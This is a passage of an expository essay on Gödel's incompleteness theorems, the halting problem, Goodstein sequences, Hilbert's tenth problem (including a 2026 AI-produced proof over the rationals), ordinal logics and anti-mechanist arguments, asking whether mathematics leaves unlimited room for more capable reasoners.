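# Does Mathematics Give Unlimited Room for More Capable Reasoners?

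## What does it mean to say that mathematics has fixed rules and no end?

Mathematicians study numbers, shapes, sets and other abstract objects, and they settle questions about them by proof. A proof is an argument that starts from stated assumptions and reaches its conclusion by permitted steps. Since the late nineteenth century, logicians have known how to write down the assumptions and steps exactly enough for a machine to check them. In that sense the rules are fixed, like those of a board game. Yet mathematicians have never come near the end of what the rules allow, and in 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed list of such rules settles every question about the whole numbers.

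Noughts and crosses has fixed rules but ends within nine moves. A child who has learned to play it perfectly has reached its ceiling, the level of performance beyond which more capability brings no further gain. Mathematics also has fixed rules, but if it never ends, a more capable reasoner, human or machine, may always have headroom there, meaning room to do better than a less capable one at the same kind of task. Whether that follows depends on what "never ends" means, and some of its possible meanings are easy to satisfy.

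### Axioms, rules and a proof that 1 + 1 = 2

A formal system consists of a precise language, some starting statements (the axioms), and rules of inference for getting new statements from old ones. The standard small example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Its language has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so S0 is one and SS0 is two. Two axioms govern addition: a + 0 = a, and a + Sb = S(a + b). Others deal with multiplication and S. The most powerful is the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and Sn has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it.

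Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, an essay on how AI systems might explore mathematics by themselves, give S0 + S0 = SS0 as a sample statement of PA. In ordinary notation it is 1 + 1 = 2, and its proof takes three lines:

1. S0 + 0 = S0 (the axiom a + 0 = a, with S0 in place of a)
2. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) (the axiom a + Sb = S(a + b), with S0 in place of a and 0 in place of b)
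3. S0 + S0 = SS0 (line 1 allows S0 to replace S0 + 0 inside line 2)

A formal proof is any finite list of this kind, where each line either comes straight from an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is a statement that has such a proof. Correct grammar is not enough: 0 = S0 is a perfectly well-formed statement of PA, and PA has no proof of it unless the axioms contradict one another. Nor does a simple look guarantee a simple proof. The rule a + Sb = S(a + b) comes free, as an axiom, but its mirror image Sa + b = S(a + b) does not, and as Barkeshli and colleagues point out it needs a real proof of its own. (The usual one goes by induction on b.)

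PA describes only whole numbers. The usual choice for the rest of mathematics is ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), whose axioms describe sets, or collections of things. Nearly all other mathematical objects can be built from sets. The number 0 becomes the empty set, 1 the set whose only member is 0, and 2 the set whose members are 0 and 1. Fractions, curves and infinite-dimensional spaces can also be built this way, with more work. Van Atten and Kennedy describe ZFC as still the canonical system of set theory in *Gödel's Modernism*, a study of how Gödel's thinking about unprovable statements developed.

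### What a machine can check

Mathematicians seldom write proofs in this style, because the full version of even a modest argument is very long. Proof assistants make the style practical. These programs, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), test every step of a formal proof against the rules, regardless of who or what found it. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a Scientific American article by a mathematician, stresses that they are ordinary programs with no AI in them, and that this is why they can be trusted to check an argument produced by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

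Lean and Rocq are based on dependent type theory rather than directly on PA or ZFC, but the principle is the same. In these systems a proof is an object, and the statement it proves is the object's type, roughly as "whole number" is the type of 7. For instance, a proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A followed by a proof of B. The software checks the pair by confirming that each half has the right type.

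All of this depends on the machine being able to recognise an axiom. PA has infinitely many axioms, since induction supplies one for each property that the language can express, but they are easy to recognise because they all follow a single pattern. Declaring every true statement about whole numbers an axiom would make arithmetic complete and give every truth a one-line proof, but it would mean giving up the fixed rules. As Barkeshli and colleagues explain, no machine could tell whether a given line was one of these axioms, so no machine could check the proofs.

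A "machine" here means a Turing machine, an idealised computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a fixed table gives either the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next, or an instruction to stop. For example, a machine with only one state can carry out the operation S of Peano arithmetic, which takes n to n + 1. The tape starts with n written as that many 1s in a row, and the head starts on the leftmost. The machine moves right as long as it reads 1, then writes a 1 on the first blank square and stops.

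Turing machines with larger rule tables can do more complex things, and logicians generally assume that for any step-by-step procedure, some Turing machine can carry it out. Gödel opened a 1951 lecture by saying that the greatest improvement in the field had come from a precise definition of "finite procedure", and that Turing's definition was the most satisfactory. A proof checker is such a procedure, and so is the program described next.

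### A program that lists every theorem

PA clearly has infinitely many theorems, since 0 = 0, S0 = S0, SS0 = SS0 and so on are all theorems, each with a one-line proof.

A program with no mathematical insight can list all the theorems of the system, including the deep ones. It writes out every possible string of symbols, shortest first and in alphabetical order within each length, and runs the proof checker on each. Most strings are gibberish, and the program discards them. When a string is a correct proof, the program prints the last line, which is the theorem it proves. Every theorem has a proof, and every proof is a finite string that the program will eventually reach, so every theorem eventually gets printed.

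"Eventually" can mean a very long time. With an alphabet of twenty symbols, the program has to go through more than 10³⁹ shorter strings before it reaches the three-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2. At a billion billion strings a second, that would take over 30 trillion years. And if a statement has not yet appeared on the list, we have no way to tell from the program's output whether it ever will.

A less wasteful program would work upwards from the axioms. Barkeshli and colleagues picture a system's theorems in layers, with the axioms at the bottom, then whatever one deduction yields, then whatever a second deduction yields from that. A rule that lets any number stand in for a variable would produce infinitely many statements at once, so they allow only finitely many substitutions per layer. They show how fast the layers can grow with what they call the silliest example. Joining two theorems with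 "and" gives another theorem, so pairing k theorems in every possible way gives about k² new ones. Repeating this gives about k⁴, then k⁸, and after j rounds k raised to the power 2ʲ. Ten theorems become about a hundred million after three rounds. After ten rounds the count is roughly a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, and each new theorem strings together 1,024 copies of the originals.

Nobody wants to read these theorems, which is partly why Barkeshli and colleagues chose the example to illustrate how little of what an AI explorer could prove would be worth reporting back. The construction needs only propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", where a truth table settles whether any statement is a theorem. One lists every way in which the statement's basic parts could be true or false and checks whether the whole comes out true each time. The system has infinitely many theorems,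 but accuracy still has a ceiling, because anyone who can fill in a table and has enough time gets every answer right.

### From Gödel's lecture to a superhuman mathematician

When people call mathematics inexhaustible, they usually mean that a system leaves questions open, which is a stronger claim than that it has endlessly many theorems. The word goes back at least to the Gibbs lecture that Gödel gave to the American Mathematical Society at Brown University on 26 December 1951. Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, recounts how Gödel started from a "basic fact" that he named the "incompletability or inexhaustibility of mathematics", and took his own theorems of 1931 as its clearest proof. Propositional calculus, PA and ZFC all have endlessly many theorems, but propositional calculus leaves no questions open, while PA and ZFC do if they are consistent.

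The lecture stayed in manuscript until 1995, so when the physicist Freeman Dyson took up the same idea in the 1970s, he drew it from the theorem itself and from a popular account by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) worked out whether life could last forever in a universe that never stops expanding. He tentatively concluded that it could, on a finite store of energy, if certain assumptions about how living things adapt to cold are correct. If so, he wrote, physics and astronomy would have their own analogue of Gödel's theorem, which had shown that "the world of pure mathematics is inexhaustible". He explained that any finite set of axioms leaves some meaningful questions unanswered. He was more careful about the physical world, saying only that he hoped for something similar.

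The word "meaningful" goes beyond what the 1931 theorem proves by itself. Van Atten and Kennedy observe that the unprovable sentences Gödel constructed are clearly unlike anything that has come up in mathematical practice. Some other open sentences are less remote, such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns how many points there are on a line. But showing that the standard axioms leave it open took separate proofs, by Gödel in 1938 and Paul Cohen in 1963.

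Dyson later relied on the idea more heavily, arguing in a 2004 review of a book on string theory that science is inexhaustible because mathematics is part of science and Gödel had shown mathematics to be inexhaustible. Fallis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, found this very strange from someone who insists in the same review that theories must make testable predictions. The complaint seems fair, because unanswered questions about whole numbers do not, without further argument, give physicists anything new to measure.

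AI has shifted the discussion to who does the proving. Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, gave a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025 called *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?* According to its abstract, doubters often hold that AI cannot get beyond its human-made training data, or that Gödel's theorem and similar results are an insurmountable barrier. Arora answers the Gödel objection by defining a superhuman AI mathematician as "one that can prove more theorems than humans have" (quoted in Mols, 2025, *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*). The limits that Gödel and Turing found prevent any machine from settling all of mathematics, but they still allow one to outdo people, who have proved only a small part of what is provable.

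This works as a reply to the doubters, but it is a flawed measure of ability because it sets no time limit and does not weigh theorems by their value. If "more" means a larger number, then pairing ten known theorems with "and" for four rounds produces ten million billion new ones, so a few lines of code would count as a superhuman mathematician. Skuse's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* gives a fuller wording, in which the machine proves, over time, "strictly more than the set of theorems humans have proven". That suggests everything humans have proved and more, which is a much better test. But the program that lists all theorems also passes it if "over time" can mean trillions of years. Arora obviously meant neither program, so what he meant must include a time limit and some idea of which theorems count.

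### Three claims in one phrase

"Mathematics has no end" can therefore stand for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

Mathematics has no end in one sense because its theorems never run out. This is almost trivially true of PA, ZFC and even propositional calculus. It has no bearing on ability, since a program without any insight can keep producing new theorems forever.

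If two reasoners use the same axioms and have unlimited time, the better one cannot reach any theorem that the weaker one can't, because even the listing program eventually reaches every theorem provable from those axioms. The better reasoner can reach more only if time is short and good search beats blind search, or if it finds sound new axioms that the program was never given.

The last claim is that the theorems the better reasoner reaches are worth having. This can be false even when the better reasoner is certain to reach more theorems. A computer with more memory can always prove endlessly many multiplication facts about numbers too long for a smaller computer to store, but hardly anyone has a use for them. Neither PA nor ZFC has a symbol for "interesting", so a proof assistant cannot check this claim, and any test of it needs an outside standard. Barkeshli and colleagues propose one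 for AI systems meant to discover mathematics on their own. They say such a system should pick out a small number of its results as discoveries, give reasons for the choice, and count a theorem as new only if it does not follow easily from what the system already knows. That last condition alone would exclude every statement in the "and" example.

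## What do Gödel's theorems prove about mathematics being unfinished?

Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931 apply to every formal system that is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and contains enough arithmetic for ordinary calculations with whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never has proofs of both a statement and its negation. The first theorem states that in any such system, some statement in the system's language has neither a proof nor a disproof. Logicians call such a statement independent of the system. The second theorem states that no such system contains a proof of its own consistency.

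All three conditions are needed. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it leaves no question open. Taking every truth about whole numbers as an axiom would also leave no question open, but it breaks the second condition. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, so an algorithm can answer every question in that fragment. Popular accounts often replace the second condition with a simpler one. For example, Wolchover, in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes of a finite set of rules or axioms, but the theorems also apply to PA, which has infinitely many axioms.

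### A question that no program can settle

Gödel's own proof turns formulas into numbers and takes many pages. Sebastian Oberhoff gives a shorter proof using computer programs in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shared in *Incompleteness ex machina* (2018). The shorter proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. A program that solved this problem would be extremely useful. For example, one can easily write a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether that program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

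Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem in every case. Suppose a program H did. Given the text of any program A, H would correctly output whether A stops when run on its own text. We could then write a program D that reads the text of a program A and runs H on it. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "never stops". When D runs on its own text, H's output is about that same run, so it is wrong in both cases. Therefore H cannot exist.

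This connects to Gödel's theorems because "A stops" can be expressed as a statement about whole numbers. A single large number can encode every step of a program's complete run, so "A stops" means that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists.

Suppose a sound system, meaning one whose theorems about whole numbers are all true, settles every halting question. We could then find out whether A stops on its own text by running the program that lists all the system's theorems until either "A stops" or "A never stops" appears. One of them must eventually appear, and it will be correct. But this procedure would do the job of H, which is impossible. So for at least one program A, neither statement ever appears, and the system leaves the question open. That A never stops, because if it did, its run, written out step by step, would prove that it stops.

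Gödel's theorem does not require the system to be sound. The American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough, which is a weaker condition because a consistent system can have false theorems. A slightly different program, R, gives his result. Given the text of a program A, R searches the system's proofs one by one for a proof that A prints YES when run on its own text, or a proof that it does not. If R finds a proof that A prints YES, R prints NO and stops. If R finds a proof that A does not print YES, R prints YES and stops.

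R can be run on its own text. If the system could prove that R then prints YES, or that it doesn't, R would find a proof and do the opposite. The system could also prove what R actually did by tracing the run, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof either way, and R searches forever without printing anything.

The second theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, follows with little extra work. The last paragraph shows that R never prints YES if the system is consistent, and this reasoning is elementary enough to formalise within PA or any stronger system. If PA could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that R never prints YES, which a consistent PA cannot do.

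Adding "R never prints YES" as a new axiom closes this gap, but a program can still list the axioms of the enlarged system, so one can write a new R for it. Juliette Kennedy, a philosopher of mathematics at the University of Helsinki, says in Wolchover's article that every consistent extension of PA whose axioms follow a rule is also incomplete.

### Open statements about ordinary things

The behaviour of R is of interest only for proving Gödel's theorem. If all independent statements were like that, incompleteness might never affect ordinary mathematics. But PA also leaves open some statements that mathematicians would recognise as normal questions about numbers. One of the easiest to explain is about sequences that the British logician Reuben Goodstein described in 1944.

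We can build a sequence by writing a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also in base 2, then changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1. We write the result in base 3 in the same way, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. The sequence that starts from 3 is short. Since 3 = 2 + 1, changing the 2 to a 3 gives 4, and subtracting 1 gives 3. In base 3 this is a single 3, which becomes a 4, and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. The number is now smaller than the base, so changing the base has no further effect, and the sequence falls by 1 at each step: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

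Starting from 4 looks very different.

| Base | Number | Written in that base |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 |

The last digit drops by one at each step and reaches zero at base 5. The next subtraction breaks up one of the larger terms, leaving a new last digit of 5. The last digit reaches zero again at bases 11, 23 and 47, with the base roughly doubling each time. The number keeps growing for an extremely long time, but the larger terms eventually run out too, and the sequence reaches 0 when the base is 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 1, a number with more than 121 million digits.

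Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. The proof uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and much later ω·2, ω² and ω to the power ω. The proof replaces the base in each row of the table with ω. The first row becomes ω to the power ω, the second ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and the third ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. (With ordinals the multiplier goes last.) Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, because ω replaces every base. Subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller, so the ordinals keep decreasing even while the numbers grow.

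Descending sequences of ordinals cannot go on forever. Any step down from ω lands on a whole number, and however large that number is, only finitely many steps remain. Applying the same reasoning repeatedly covers ω·2, ω² and the rest.

Larger starting numbers need taller towers of powers of ω. For each tower, PA can prove that every descent from it ends, but it has no single proof for all the towers. In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that the general claim about all towers, combined with very elementary reasoning, proves PA consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA therefore cannot prove the general claim if PA is consistent. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Goodstein's theorem has the same strength, so a proof of it in PA would lead to a proof in PA that PA is consistent.

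PA cannot prove the general statement, but it can prove the statement for any particular starting number, because the run is finite and one can in principle write it out. ZFC, which has the ordinals, easily proves the general statement.

Paris and Leo Harrington had found another example in 1977, a variant of Frank Ramsey's 1930 theorem about patterns. A simple case of Ramsey's theorem is that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The theorem also covers larger groups, more than two kinds of relation, and relations among three or more people at a time. For any size one chooses, every sufficiently large party contains a group of that size whose members are all related in the same way. PA can prove this. In Paris and Harrington's variant, the guests are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the group must also have at least as many members as the lowest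 number in it. The theorem is still true with this condition, but PA can no longer prove it.

ZFC also leaves some questions undecided, and the best known is the continuum hypothesis. It states that the members of any infinite set of points on a line can be paired one-to-one either with the whole numbers or with all the points on the line, so no size of infinity lies between those two. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute the hypothesis, and Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it, both assuming that ZFC is consistent. Unlike Goodstein's theorem, it has no accepted answer from a stronger system. Some extra axioms make it true and others make it false, and the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein told Wolchover that logicians are divided over which to adopt.

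### Equations that no method can sort

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 problems. The tenth asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers, including negative ones. Poonen's *Undecidability in Number Theory* shows how much such equations can vary in difficulty. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 29 has the easy solution 3, 1, 1. For 30, the smallest solution has numbers of up to ten digits and was not found until 1999. The case of 33 was still unsolved when Poonen wrote, but Andrew Booker found a solution with sixteen-digit numbers in 2019.

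A computer searching for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation will find one if there is one, and otherwise will search forever. Waiting for a program to stop is similar, since the wait never ends if the program runs forever. A theorem of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich makes this connection exact. The equation a = 2x has a whole-number solution x exactly when a is even, so it picks out the even numbers. In the same way, a = x² + y² picks out the sums of two squares. The theorem states that for every set of whole numbers a program can list, some polynomial equation picks out that set. Davis, Putnam and Robinson proved this in 1961 for equations that may also have unknowns as exponents. Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 by using the Fibonacci numbers to show that polynomials alone can express exponentiation.

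All possible programs can be numbered, and a master program can run them side by side, a few steps each in turn, and print the number of each one that stops. Because a program can list these numbers, the theorem gives a single polynomial equation that has a solution for a given a exactly when program number a stops. A method for deciding which equations have solutions would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. The mathematician Peter Koymans, speaking to Quanta Magazine (2025), called Hilbert's tenth problem "a very natural version of that dream" of a complete and systematic approach to mathematics. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* gives a machine-checked version of the argument as a chain of computable translations, each turning one problem into another with the same yes-or-no answer.

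The theorem also lets us restate Gödel's second theorem in terms of equations. A program can search the theorems of ZFC for a contradiction and stop if it finds one. There is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when this program stops. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but ZFC cannot prove that it has none.

For over half a century nobody knew whether the same holds when the unknowns may be fractions. Allowing more numbers can make such questions easier. For example, Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every case when the unknowns may be any real numbers. The obvious way to prove that no algorithm exists for fractions is to find polynomial equations that pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. Adding those equations to any whole-number problem would turn it into a problem about fractions.

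Equations that pick out the whole numbers among the fractions were very hard to find. Robinson gave a definition in 1949, but it used both "there is" and "for all", and an equation can only express that solutions exist. Jochen Koenigsmann came close in 2016 with equations that pick out all the fractions that are *not* whole numbers. A conjecture by Barry Mazur implied that equations for the whole numbers themselves could not exist.

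On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm decides which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. It was part of a large release of results from what OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. The proof is 62 pages long (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*) and gets round the old obstacle by not defining the whole numbers at all. *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) quotes the paper's acknowledgement that it gives "no single existential definition" of them.

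The proof works with an elliptic curve, a curve given by an equation such as y² = x³ − d²x, on which two points can be added to give a third. In OpenAI's curve, d involves √2, and the proof uses the points whose coordinates have the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. Doubling all these points leaves only the multiples of one point P, so the point nP can represent the whole number n. Adding two such points then corresponds to adding their whole numbers. Polynomial equations can express this addition, but multiplication is much harder to express.

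*Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) introduces the proof with a short, simplified argument. (Z is the set of whole numbers and Q the set of fractions.) The argument includes a test, written as equations, that every whole number passes. A fraction fails if some odd prime divides its denominator an odd number of times, so 5/3 fails. The test does not exclude 5/9, so more equations tie a fraction t to a point nP and force the difference t − n to be divisible by many primes. If t is not a whole number, the difference would have to be impossibly large, except in finitely many cases that one can exclude by hand.

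This simplified version assumes three unproved conjectures, including the *abc* conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Kozachinskiy and colleagues explain how OpenAI avoided assuming them. In place of *abc*, OpenAI proved an exponentially weaker bound, using a second paper from the release, on the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture. Another companion paper, on elliptic curves, replaces the second conjecture, and a version of the Green–Tao theorem on patterns in the primes replaces the third. The October proof therefore depends on two other new OpenAI papers. Thanases Pheidas set out its main strategy in 2000 and expected it to succeed, though OpenAI's paper does not cite him.

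Sun soon showed that no algorithm works even for equations in 48 unknowns, whereas OpenAI's paper had given no bound on the number of unknowns. For whole numbers, ten unknowns are enough to rule out an algorithm. In November, Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of Z in Q*, found the missing equations without using either of the companion papers. An AI-generated preprint by Elliot Glazer had proposed an unconditional definition on 5 November. Bhargava and Burungale mention the preprint but had not examined it.

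The last step of the proof is simple. A fraction with denominator n in lowest terms is either a whole number or at least 1/n away from every whole number. So if it lies in an interval shorter than 1/n that also contains a whole number, it must be that whole number. The hard part is writing equations that guarantee such a short interval for every denominator. The result also refutes Mazur's conjecture that the fractional solutions of any system of equations cluster into finitely many connected pieces, because the solutions of equations that pick out the whole numbers form infinitely many pieces, at least one for each whole number.

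### The same limit for every reasoner

An AI model proved that no algorithm can do this job. The model is itself a program, but it could prove this because it only had to prove one theorem, while the theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every equation. Aaronson, like Arora, saw no barrier to capable AI in Gödel's and Turing's results, which exclude only an infallible procedure for choosing which unproved statements to accept.

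The theorems also do not give people an advantage over machines. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that they do, because a human mathematician can see that an unprovable sentence of Gödel's kind is true. But to see that R never prints YES, one must know that the system is consistent. Aaronson objects that human mathematicians are not absolutely certain of that, any more than machines would be.

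The theorems also leave open how much of the mathematics people care about is impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. In 2018 Aaronson thought it was still unknown whether any major open problem outside set theory is independent of those axioms. One example he gave was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The logician Rachael Alvir points out in Wolchover's article that Gödel described his sentences as undecidable only relative to one system, and that a larger system can settle them. Choosing a larger system means accepting new axioms, and the theorems don't show whether cleverer reasoners choose better ones.

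Within one system, the limit is the same for everyone. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, neither the best mathematician nor a program that lists all its theorems can prove Goodstein's theorem from its axioms. A student who also accepts a little set theory can prove the theorem in a page.

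## Does going beyond the current axioms take more intelligence?

Anyone who trusts a formal system can extend it by adding the statement that the system is consistent, which for PA is written Con(PA). If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), so PA + Con(PA) has theorems that PA lacks. A person who believes the axioms of PA must also believe Con(PA), because true axioms have only true consequences and so never lead to a contradiction. The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either, so we can add that statement too, and then repeat the step.

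Each new axiom settles at least one more question about polynomial equations. Adding these axioms takes no intelligence, because a short program can print them one after another for as long as it runs.

In *Godel ad infinitum* (2000), a post to a logicians' mailing list, the Swedish logician Torkel Franzén explained why our mathematical knowledge seems inexhaustible. Any system we recognise as sound has a stronger extension that we also recognise as sound. This is easy to accept for the first few extensions, but it gets complicated once there are infinitely many. Franzén's book *Inexhaustibility* (2004) is about where this leads.

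### Past the whole numbers

If PA is stage 0, then PA + Con(PA) is stage 1. Stage ω, named after the first ordinal beyond the whole numbers, collects the axioms of all the finite stages. A program can still list these axioms, so Gödel's theorems still apply. Adding the statement that stage ω is consistent gives stage ω + 1. The process can continue through every ordinal that a program can describe.

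A consistency statement has to refer to the axioms through some description, in effect a program that lists them. PA has a standard description, but as Franzén points out, an arbitrary extension of PA has none. Two programs may list the same axioms even though PA cannot prove that they do. The axiom "What this program lists is consistent" can then be much stronger for one program than for the other.

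In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing showed how much can depend on the way an ordinal is described. He studied "ordinal logics", which assign a formal system to each description of an ordinal. Some statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, say that every whole number passes a test that a program can carry out. Turing proved that each true statement of this kind is provable at stage ω + 1 under some description of that ordinal.

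This apparent way round Gödel's first theorem depends on a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* includes a simpler version that already works at the first step. A program lists the axioms of PA while testing even numbers against Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds a counterexample, it adds 0 = S0 to the list. We then add to PA the axiom that whatever this program lists is consistent. PA can prove that a counterexample would make the list inconsistent, so the new axiom yields Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines.

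If the conjecture is true, the program lists only the axioms of PA, and the new axiom is just an odd way of stating that PA is consistent. But we can know that the program lists nothing else only if we already know that the conjecture is true. Turing's own proof puts the same trick in the description of ω, and doesn't need the infinitely many consistency axioms collected along the way. Turing called the theorem "of no value". He wrote that it would make Fermat's Last Theorem provable, but only by assuming it in disguise.

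Turing also hoped to prove more complicated truths, such as those of the form "for every number there is a larger one with this property", by adding stronger axioms called reflection principles. The reflection principle for a statement A is the axiom "if the system proves A, then A". The logician Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that these axioms are not enough. If the system proves A, the axiom adds nothing. If it does not, then "no number encodes a proof of A" is a true statement of the simple form "every number passes this check", and the axiom follows from it. So these axioms prove nothing beyond what follows from PA and all true statements of that simple form, and those statements, even with PA, leave some of the more complicated truths unproved.

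Feferman then found a stronger reflection principle, which covers all numbers in a single axiom: for every n, if the system proves that n has a given property, then n has it. Adding this principle repeatedly, far enough along a suitable description of an ordinal, makes it possible to prove any true statement of arithmetic.

In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give a simpler proof that shows where the result depends on the truth of the statement being proved. For any arithmetical statement A, they construct a computable ordering that has an infinite descent exactly when A is false. Repeating reflection along this ordering gives a system that can prove A. But the repetition is trustworthy only if the ordering has no infinite descent, and knowing that amounts to knowing that A is true.

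Turing considered measuring the depth of a theorem by how many steps it needs, but he suspected that this assumed too much. Pakhomov and colleagues confirm his suspicion. Any true statement of the form "for every … there is … for every …" needs at most ω + 1 steps along some ordering, however hard it is to prove by other means, so the number of steps depends on how the statement is worded.

One also cannot choose a good sequence of descriptions once and for all. Any single description leads to a system whose theorems a program can list, so that system is incomplete. Some infinite paths through the descriptions lead to every truth of arithmetic, but identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves, as Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*.

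Logicians later closed the loophole by allowing steps along an ordering only after an earlier stage has proved that the ordering has no infinite descent. Franzén describes these "autonomous" progressions as an attempt to capture what one can prove from a given system by such extensions alone. A program can list everything they prove, so they are also incomplete. A person who trusts the whole procedure can add its consistency as a new axiom and start again.

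Turing divided mathematical reasoning into ingenuity and intuition. Ingenuity is finding a useful arrangement of steps, and within a fixed system patience can replace it, because one can search through all the proofs. Intuition is making judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning, such as that a certain ordering has no infinite descent. Turing designed his ordinal logics to isolate those judgements. His results imply that no program can make all of them correctly, but leave open whether a more intelligent reasoner would make more of them correctly. In a footnote, he said he was ignoring the "most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others".

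### Either the mind or the problems

If people can always recognise a further true axiom, perhaps no machine can match them. Gödel considered this idea in his 1951 lecture and reached a more guarded conclusion. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) reconstructs his argument step by step. It concerns an idealised human mind that has unlimited time and never makes a mistake.

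Suppose a program lists exactly the statements this mind can prove. If the mind could also prove that everything on the list is true, it could prove that the list is consistent. But by the second incompleteness theorem, the statement that the list is consistent is not on the list, which contradicts the assumption. So such a program may exist, but the mind could never be certain that its output is correct. If the program does exist, there are also true statements the mind could never prove, including some that say a particular polynomial equation has no solution.

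Either no program can list everything the idealised mind can prove, or some problems about equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human could conceive would settle them. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact" and noted that both halves might be true. He believed only the first, that the mind surpasses every machine, but did not claim to have proved it. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), he thought the difference was evident in the mind's ability to come up with new axioms. But he warned that if the mind were a machine, its inability to understand itself would wrongly look like inexhaustibility.

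The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that the mind surpasses every machine, and Penrose argued the same in 1989 on much the same grounds. Hilary Putnam had already made the usual reply in 1960, against a similar argument by Nagel and Newman. He objected that a person must first know that the machine's system is consistent. Without that knowledge, the person can prove only "if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", and the machine can prove that too.

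History gives reason to doubt that we could know whether a system capturing all our own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years working out a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Turing refused to rely on an ordinal logic built on the system Gödel had used in 1931, because nobody knew whether all its theorems about numbers were true.

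Koellner tests the argument by stating as formal axioms everything that supporters of Lucas seem to assume about truth and the idealised mind. These assumptions are generous; for example, the mind knows every truth of pure logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's disjunction is provable from these axioms, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson imply that its first half is not.

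In 1994 Penrose offered a new argument meant to avoid the standard reply. Suppose I am a certain formal system, and I know that I am sound. Then I can conclude that this system is still sound when we add the axiom that I am it, and so that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. The enlarged system cannot reach this conclusion, yet it contains all my reasoning and the supposition that I am the original system, so that supposition must be false. Penrose has to rule out the position, stated by David Chalmers in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), that a sound system captures our powers but cannot show that it is sound. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, objects that the argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to every sentence, including sentences about truth. Such a notion leads to contradictions by itself, as in "this sentence is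 not true", so the contradiction Penrose derives need not show that I am not a formal system.

The argument is also of little use for understanding actual mathematicians, who make mistakes and run out of time. They propose new axioms rather than deducing them with certainty from old ones, then work out the consequences and drop any axiom that leads to a contradiction. Gödel's theorems do not prevent a program from doing the same.

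### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

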